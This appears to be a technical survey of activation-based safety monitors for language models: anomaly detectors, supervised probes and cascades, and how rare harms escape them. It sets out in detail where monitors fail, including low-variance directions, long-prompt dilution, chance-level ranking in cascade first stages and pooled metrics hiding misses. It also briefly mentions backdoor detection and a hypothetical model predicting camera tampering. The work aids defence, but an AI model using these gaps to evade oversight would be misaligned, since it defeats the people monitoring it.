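Inverting Σ keeps the same vectors and replaces each λ with 1/λ. Writing y_i for the projection of x − μ on u_i, the squared distance becomes

Δ²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_D²/λ_D

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations by which x departs from normal along one PC.

Suppose normal data has a variance of 100 along a noisy direction and 0.01 along a quiet one. An activation 20 units from the mean along the noisy direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 400/100 = 4. An activation only 1 unit from the mean along the quiet direction has a squared distance of 1/0.01 = 100, so it is far more unusual by this measure. If a monitor keeps only the top principal component, which is the noisy direction, the second activation scores 0 and looks normal.

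A few unnoticed harmful examples in the normal data barely change the Mahalanobis distance, because a rare class adds little variance. PCA drops the direction associated with a rare harm for the same reason.

### Quiet directions in image models

Much of the evidence about low-variance directions comes from image classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ten-class photograph classifier whose final activations have 512 dimensions. Logistic regression on the top nine principal components classified the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. Using only components 10 to 512, accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

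They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect foreign images, which were photographs of house numbers. PCs 10 to 512, which were nearly useless for classification, gave an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full distance. The top nine PCs gave 0.88.

This contrast is a little weaker than it looks. Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class's mean before running PCA for detection but not for classification, so the two sets of nine PCs differ. When they skipped the subtraction for detection too, PCs 10 to 512 still scored 0.94, but they give no score for the top nine. The comparison is also between 503 directions and nine, and the top nine still hold much of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.88. Finally, nine directions are enough to separate ten class means, so training may have pushed everything relevant to classification into about that many. A language model has to make far more than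 ten distinctions, and its important and unimportant directions may not separate as clearly.

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on an image model's activations for normal images. They then scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance of its residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. On microscope images of cells, they compared the size of residuals from foreign and normal images along each PC. The ratio of foreign to normal size was on average 1.64 times larger along the low-variance PCs than along the high-variance ones.

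Averaged over five tests, this score had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.816 for the plain length of the same residuals. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance, computed on the activations using class labels, scored 0.853, so most of the benefit came from scaling by variance. But the figure of 1.64 comes from foreign images so different that every distance-based or reconstruction-based method detected them almost perfectly. On the hardest test, recognising an unfamiliar category of skin lesion, the score's AUROC was only 0.592. A new harm written in ordinary language may be more like the unfamiliar lesion than the obviously foreign images.

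*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the activation changes from each layer to the next, and reports that the most telling anomalies appear in dimensions where this change normally varies little. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model's parameters, where the gradients for anomalous inputs are concentrated in directions along which the parameters can change without affecting normal behaviour. That paper mainly tests the detection of backdoors (hidden triggers trained into a model), so its finding may not extend to harmful requests.

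### Quirky language models

Anomaly detection could also help when a model's output looks normal but the reasons behind it are not. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research note from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so a detector would have to pick up something unusual in how the model arrived at it.

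Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, set up a simple version of this problem. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions about city populations. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob or one of 15 others.

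The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers tested them on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Some detectors used only the normal data, while others could also use the test activations without their labels. The best detector of the second kind first rescales activations so that normal data has equal variance in every direction. It then finds the direction along which the test data varies most and combines the distance along it with the full Mahalanobis distance.

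This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It would probably do worse on a rare harm, which would add far less variance to the test data than Bob's common examples did.

The Llama average is also hard to interpret because it includes three tasks on which Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was no anomaly to detect. Without those three, the mean is 0.90, but the detector still scored only 0.54 on city populations and 0.79 on sentiment, where Llama had learned the difference. With only normal data, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.49 and 0.54 on these tasks. Llama's answers depended on the character, so its activations must have carried the difference at some point, but the detectors failed to detect it.

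In *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI, the group behind the study, looked for the reason. The researchers divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance of the activations. This ratio predicted the AUROC well and was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Total variance comes mostly from high-variance directions, so a shift along a low-variance direction could have a low ratio and still be easy to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers saw only three clear cases of a low ratio with a fairly high AUROC, all in Mistral, which suggests that such shifts were uncommon in these models. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

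### Distance along the top components only

Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring Mahalanobis distance along the top principal components alone. Their paper gives no results for this, but EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report on Mistral, does. The table compares the two distances after combining scores across layers.

| Task | AUROC, all dimensions | AUROC, top PCs only |
|---|---|---|
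| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.754 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.367 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.673 |

EleutherAI reports an average score of 0.871 using all dimensions and 0.796 using only the top principal components, although the nine values in its table for the top components average 0.83. By either figure, discarding the low-variance directions made detection worse overall. But most of the loss comes from two tasks, and one of them, the science questions, is a poor test. Over 95% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and over 95% were "false" for the hard ones, so a detector could easily flag a change of answer as a change of character.

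The hemisphere task is therefore the only clear case of a large loss. On sentiment and sentence implication, the top PCs did better than the full distance. For city populations, the researchers' plots of a middle layer show Alice and Bob separating along the first PC, so the small loss from truncation is unsurprising.

### One angle and 200 safe prompts

Llorente-Saguer, in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, reports a much stronger result for compression. The detector, LatentBiopsy, takes the last token's activation for 200 harmless prompts and finds their first PC, c. It then reduces each new activation f to one angle:

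θ = arccos( (f · c) / ‖f‖ )

The anomaly score rises as θ moves further from its average on the harmless prompts, in either direction. Scoring both directions matters because harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in one family of models and smaller angles in the other.

Llorente-Saguer tested a base version, a chat version and a version with refusal removed from each of two Qwen families. Across these six models, the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from held-out harmless ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. Using angles to two, three or four principal components lowered the AUROC by at least 0.033 in every model. Removing refusal changed it by less than 0.005 compared with the chat version, which fits other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

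The angle depends on more than the projection on c, because the formula also divides by the activation's length across all dimensions. LatentBiopsy therefore shows that one number can be enough on this test, but not that the first PC alone contains the information. Llorente-Saguer also did not compare the angle with a Mahalanobis distance over all dimensions.

The test itself raises more serious doubts. The models in both families have fewer than a billion parameters. All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and all the harmless ones used to calculate these AUROCs came from Alpaca. The angles for harmful prompts varied much less than those for harmless prompts, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 radians compared with 0.18 to 0.27. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely reason is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template. If so, LatentBiopsy may detect the template, and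 the result for models without refusal would provide little evidence about harmfulness.

In all six models, LatentBiopsy also perfectly separated AdvBench prompts from harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. The separation could reflect a difference in format rather than intent. Because LatentBiopsy uses only the last token's activations, even a consistent difference in final punctuation might be enough to produce it.

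Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the best AUROC on the evaluation data, which included the harmful prompts. The full procedure therefore used examples of harm, even though fitting the score did not. The choice of layer probably matters less than the choice of datasets, because AUROC was above 0.88 at every layer and varied by less than 0.08 within each model.

The false-alarm rate is another weakness. At the threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts, 87.5% to 92.8% of alarms were correct. Because the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this means the detector flagged 7% to 13% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold can miss almost all harmful prompts because they cluster tightly. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, they lie about 2.3 standard deviations from the harmless average. If harmless angles follow a bell curve, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would be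 at 2.6 standard deviations and would catch less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Larger models and more varied harm

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. The unsafe examples were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks produced by eight methods. They also trained a linear probe on labelled unsafe examples for comparison.

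| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis, caught at 5% false alarms | Supervised probe AUROC | Supervised probe, caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 45.8% | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 40.9% | 0.972 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 45.8% | 0.993 | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42.1% | 0.990 | 94.8% |
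| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64.1% | 0.983 | 94.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance detects much of the harm without using any harmful examples, but at the same false-alarm rate it detects far less than the probe. The probe was trained on the kinds of harm it is tested on, so the gap measures how much detection is lost by not using available labels. The probe's detection rate could be much lower on a kind of harm missing from its training data.

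All the detectors fitted only to safe data scored below 0.80 on the smallest model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the model's representations. But the supervised probe reached 0.982 on the same model, so the activations did contain information that separated the classes, which the anomaly detectors did not use. These low scores are also a reason to doubt that LatentBiopsy would score as well on even smaller Qwen models if the data were more varied.

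These activations came from the last token of the model's reply, so the detectors may have succeeded partly by detecting refusals, which would not help them catch a jailbreak that worked.

Chen and colleagues also tested a form of compression. They used sparse autoencoders to convert activations into dictionary features, grouped the safe examples into clusters, and measured each new example's distance from the nearest cluster's centre. One version used all the features, and another kept only those most often active on safe text. The second version raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 in GPT-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 in Gemma, where it kept just 25 features. This is surprising because it drops the features that safe text seldom activates, so we might expect it to miss unusual harms. In the other four models, the AUROC changed by at most 0.014.

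This distance doesn't divide by variance, so the experiment doesn't show that discarding rare features would improve a Mahalanobis distance. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance on activations did better than the compressed version in Gemma (0.901 against 0.856) but worse in GPT-oss (0.843 against 0.900).

### When discarding dimensions helps

An anomaly detector doesn't know which direction matters, so every dimension it keeps adds random variation to the score. For normal data with a Gaussian distribution in k dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). A shift of δ standard deviations adds only δ² to the average, however many dimensions there are. When k is large, the AUROC is approximately

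AUROC ≈ Φ( δ² / (2√(k + δ²)) )

The table applies this to a harm that shifts activations by 5 standard deviations along one direction. The values for one and ten dimensions come from a more accurate calculation because the approximation is rougher there.

| Dimensions kept | AUROC if the harm's direction is among them | AUROC if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
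| 100 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| All 4,096 | 0.58 | – |

A supervised probe on the right direction would have an AUROC above 0.999 in every row. An anomaly detector works much better after compression if the compression happens to keep that direction, and fails if it does not. This could explain why the top PCs did better on two of EleutherAI's tasks and much worse on the hemisphere task. It could also explain LatentBiopsy's result, if the difference in format between AdvBench and Alpaca lies along a direction in which harmless prompts vary a lot.

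The full distance can still detect a shift that is large compared with the normal spread. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 20 standard deviations gives an AUROC above 0.99. In the earlier example, that is 2 units along the quiet direction and 200 along the noisy one.

Small deviations along many PCs can also add up to a detectable difference. Suppose foreign images have the same mean as normal ones but 20% more variance along every PC. Nine PCs would then give an AUROC of about 0.60, while 503 would give 0.98. Kamoi and Kobayashi observed a similar pattern, in which foreign images varied more than normal ones even along PCs with little normal variance. A photograph of a house number probably differs from one of an animal in hundreds of small ways, but a plainly worded request for help with a crime may differ from a harmless request in only a few. If so, the image results overstate how much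 the low-variance directions would help detect harmful text.

Whether to compress therefore depends on the harm. A designer who can guess where in the activations a new harm will appear should keep few dimensions, but these guesses are least reliable for harms that nobody has anticipated.

### The cost of keeping every dimension

The full Mahalanobis distance needs an estimate of the variance along every direction, and this takes a lot of data. With 200 prompts and 896 dimensions, as in LatentBiopsy's smaller models, at least 697 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the formula would divide by it. Even when there are more samples than dimensions, the estimated variances along quiet directions tend to be too small. For Gaussian data, new harmless activations then score too high on average, by a factor of

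(n − 1) / (n − D − 2)

where n is the number of samples and D the number of dimensions. With D = 4,096, the factor is about 2.0 for 8,192 samples and about 1.02 for 206,000. A designer can correct the average by setting the threshold on separate harmless data, but the errors in individual directions still blur the ranking. Di Salvo and colleagues found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance generally did worse when they moved from activations of 384 numbers to activations of 768, and suggest that poor covariance estimates were the cause.

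A common shortcut is to estimate one variance per coordinate and ignore how the coordinates vary together. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* does this within each layer. The shortcut needs far less data, but it can miss quiet directions that don't line up with the coordinates. If we rotate the earlier two-dimensional example by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of about 50, and the shift of 1 along the quiet direction scores 0.02 instead of 100. Such misaligned quiet directions are probably common, since no axis of the residual stream is special.

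Anomaly detectors also flag harmless text that is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless data to their test, one about everyday situations and one of ordinary conversations with an assistant. The compressed detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. It was below 0.5 in three of them, which means the detector tended to rank harmless examples as more anomalous than harmful ones.

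The researchers corrected this with a small amount of labelled data, 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. Harmful examples and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers used the labels to adjust the scores within each cluster. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, about the same as the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981. But the adjustment uses examples of the harms the detector is tested on, which anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary. It could also lower the score of a new harm that fell into the same clusters as the unfamiliar harmless text.

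## Monitors in deployed systems and the counting of rare misses

The activation monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described for their own products are supervised probes, trained on labelled examples of harm. These probes read whole activations and compress them to a score only at the end, using directions learned from the labels. They therefore avoid the losses that come from choosing directions by variance. They still have to fit many kinds of harm into one score. They also have to reduce the activations of thousands of tokens to one decision, which can lose information too.

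### Anthropic's probe and cascade

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that stops Anthropic's model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each token while Claude is writing. It joins the activations from all L layers end to end and gives every number a weight. This amounts to projecting each layer's activation h on a direction of its own and adding up the results:

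z = w₁ · h₁ + … + w_L · h_L + b

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe reduces 188,416 numbers per token to one. That takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while a separate language model with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations to process the same token.

The training labels describe whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one open with the same paragraph, ordinary training therefore pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token would be less likely to trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training error at each position in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is the averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. With this weighting,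 scoring the shared paragraph as harmless adds almost nothing to the training error, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get forbidden answers. Each monitor's threshold gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did best with both changes and worst with neither. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded when it used all layers, and it always did worse with fewer. Keeping only some layers therefore loses information that a linear probe can use. The test doesn't show whether different layers represent different aspects of harm or give repeated noisy readings of the same one.

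The probe did almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores gave fewer misses than using either alone. The classifier's ranking of the exchanges also agreed more with a second text classifier's ranking than with the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those in the text classifiers.

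This kind of independence is valuable because if two monitors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But the probe and the text classifiers learned from similar training data, so both could miss a kind of harm that is absent from it. A correlation over all the test exchanges can't rule this out.

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap monitor decides what a more expensive one will check. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted sum:

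final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier one that ran a text classifier on all traffic.

A cascade catches more harm with a weak probe than the probe would alone, because the probe's threshold can be much lower. In the earlier example, a new harm shared 16% of its squared shift with familiar harms, and the probe's AUROC was 0.90. If the probe worked alone and flagged 0.05% of harmless text, it would catch about 7% of this harm. If it instead sent 5.5% of harmless text to a second stage that made no mistakes, the cascade would catch about 59%.

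If the probe ranks a kind of harm no better than chance, the cascade would miss most examples of it, because the probe would send only 5.5% of them to the classifier. Even for those, the classifier's score would have to be 1.2 points higher to offset each point by which the probe's score fell short.

Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, compared with five in 569,000 on a cascade without a probe. These counts are too small to rank the two systems. If the production system were no better than the other cascade, testers would still find one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time.

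### Harm in a small part of a long input

A monitor that uses a good direction can still miss harmful text if it combines token scores badly. If 100 harmful tokens in a million-token prompt each score 5 points higher, the average over the whole prompt rises by only 0.0005.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran into this problem with probes for requests about biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest text classifier they tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the largest. They then trained a probe the same way but scored each token separately, kept a running average of the scores and used the highest average. This probe did better than a classifier using 2% as much compute as the largest, but worse than one using 9%.

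Using the highest token score causes a different problem, because longer texts have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose the token scores in harmless text are independent and follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens would then flag practically every harmless text of a million tokens.

Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems with probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows error rates for some of the monitors. The researchers set the probes' thresholds using short prompts, so false-alarm rates differ between rows.

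| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | Benign multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
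| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network. Several "heads" then score every token, and each head takes a weighted average of its scores, with weights that also depend on the activations. The version in the fifth row has ten heads and averages only within windows of ten tokens, then uses the highest window. Another design, MultiMax, uses no averages and adds up each head's highest score:

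score = max_j (v₁ · y_j) + … + max_j (v_H · y_j)

Here y_j is the small network's output for token j, and v₁ to v_H are the directions of the H heads. Each head can respond to a different feature in a different part of the prompt, so the design keeps H directions until the last step. But it also adds up H maxima, which each tend to grow with the prompt's length. One version with 20 heads missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary ones.

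The attention probe failed on long prompts because it had learned the wrong weights from short ones. The same design missed only 1.3% when its training data included long prompts, so the activations contained the information and a weighted average could preserve it. But including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, and the windowed design did nearly as well without them. Kramár and colleagues did not report results for a linear averaging probe trained on long prompts, so it is unclear how much better training could reduce that design's 99% miss rate.

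The overall ranking would have hidden these failures. It uses a weighted average of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. By this measure, the attention probe that missed 88% of harmful long prompts had an error of 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that read the text and missed 55% of them.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The 8% refers to test data and isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5.5% of real traffic. Google has since used these findings in deploying probes against the misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks.

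### Looking for more than one alarming word

Probes that depend on the highest-scoring tokens tend to flag harmless technical conversations that contain alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce these false alarms in probes for weapons-related requests. They averaged token scores over 16-token windows, as Anthropic does in training, and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows. They also added a penalty to discourage isolated high scores in harmless exchanges.

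The strongest earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.974. The new one closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, reaching about 0.982, and raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% relative to the earlier probe. If the scores for harmful and harmless exchanges followed bell curves of equal width, the same change in AUROC would raise that share by only about 12%, from 66% to 74%. The larger gain suggests that the earlier probe gave very high scores to a few harmless exchanges. Such scores hardly affect the AUROC, but they raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%. They also fit the researchers' explanation about alarming words.

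The new probe may not require several separate pieces of evidence. The windows overlap, so one token with a very high score raises 16 of them, and the top eight could all contain it. The separate effects of the two changes were small. On chemical-weapons requests in Llama 3.1 8B, using eight windows raised the log-space AUROC from 78.9% to 81.0%, and the penalty raised it to 81.7%, but results varied between runs by nearly 3 points. Log-space AUROC gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, where Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable.

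The choice of activation made a bigger difference. On the same kind of request, probes on MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points in three models, with both kinds of probe reading all layers. The residual stream mixes attention and MLP outputs, so a linear probe on it can't weight the two separately. This may explain some of the difference, though the residual stream could also be harder to train on. He et al. report that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

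In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a broader target, any conversation whose text indicates that significant harm might follow. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on varied real-world data. The average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 means catching about a third of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 62% at 5.5%. A probe like this is therefore much more useful as the first filter in a cascade, as the researchers propose, than as the only monitor.

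### Safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic was still using probes in this role in September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model then assesses the conversation, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block it. A new kind of cyberattack will probably still look like cybersecurity, even if it doesn't resemble known attacks. Screening for the topic may therefore miss fewer new harms than screening for harmfulness, but only within that topic. Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

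Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards reached the ceiling of its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, but it pools all the categories into one detection rate, so gaps in a single category may not show. In a second test, the safeguards on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, missed some harmful requests to find weaknesses in compiled programs. Anthropic took the examples for that test from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the test would have left out any requests those probes missed.

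### How rare misses disappear from the results

As in the earlier example of a rare kind of harm, a pooled AUROC can hide a complete failure on one type, because it is an average over types:

AUROC = p₁A₁ + … + p_K A_K

Here p is a type's share of the harmful test examples and A is the AUROC for that type against all harmless examples. If a type makes up 1% of the harmful examples and the monitor ranks it at chance, an otherwise perfect AUROC falls only to 0.995. The share of harmful examples caught at a fixed false-alarm rate is also an average over types, weighted by p, so comparing monitors at matched false-alarm rates doesn't solve this problem by itself.

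Anthropic's all-layer probe missed 1.4% of 7,000 attempts, or about 100. This pooled rate would be the same whether the misses were spread evenly over every kind of request or all belonged to one kind that made up 1.4% of the test and that the probe always missed.

Separating the types leaves few examples of the rare ones. If a monitor catches all n examples of a type, the highest true miss rate m that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

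(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

| Examples tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These limits assume that the examples are independent. Ten rewordings of the same request provide less evidence than ten different requests. Testing many categories also makes the monitor look better on some of them than it is. If a monitor missed 10% of the examples in each of the 55 categories that Shah and colleagues studied, and a researcher tested ten examples from each, about 19 categories would show no misses.

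Real traffic provides even less information about misses. Suppose a system flags 500 of a million conversations, the same 0.05% rate as Anthropic's system, and catches 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Only 1.6% of its flags are correct, whereas over 99.9% would be correct on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. If the system caught none of the 10, it would still flag 492 conversations, and a difference of 8 is well within the random variation between samples of a million conversations. A low flag rate is therefore good evidence that a system seldom bothers ordinary users, but it reveals almost nothing about how many harmful conversations the system misses.

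The two missed conversations are among the 999,500 that the system did not flag. Reviewing 10,000 of these at random gives a 2% chance of finding at least one, and reviewers would need to read about 776,000 to have a 95% chance. Reviewing only the conversations that scored just below the threshold takes much less work, but if the probe ranks a type of harm no better than chance, conversations containing it can have any score. People may also try to evade a monitor, so its miss rate in use can be higher than tests on ordinary data suggest.

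Reporting results by type of harm would make some of these misses visible. For each type, a developer could give the number of independent test examples, the number missed at the threshold in use and the highest plausible miss rate. For a cascade, the developer could also report how many of these examples the probe didn't pass to the second stage, since improving that stage can't catch them.

For novel harms, the closest substitute is to repeat Fomin's leave-one-out test, leaving out types of harm instead of datasets. With 55 types and 299 examples of each, this would take 16,445 test examples and 55 rounds of training. The repeated training would take little compute for a linear probe but much more for the text classifier behind it.
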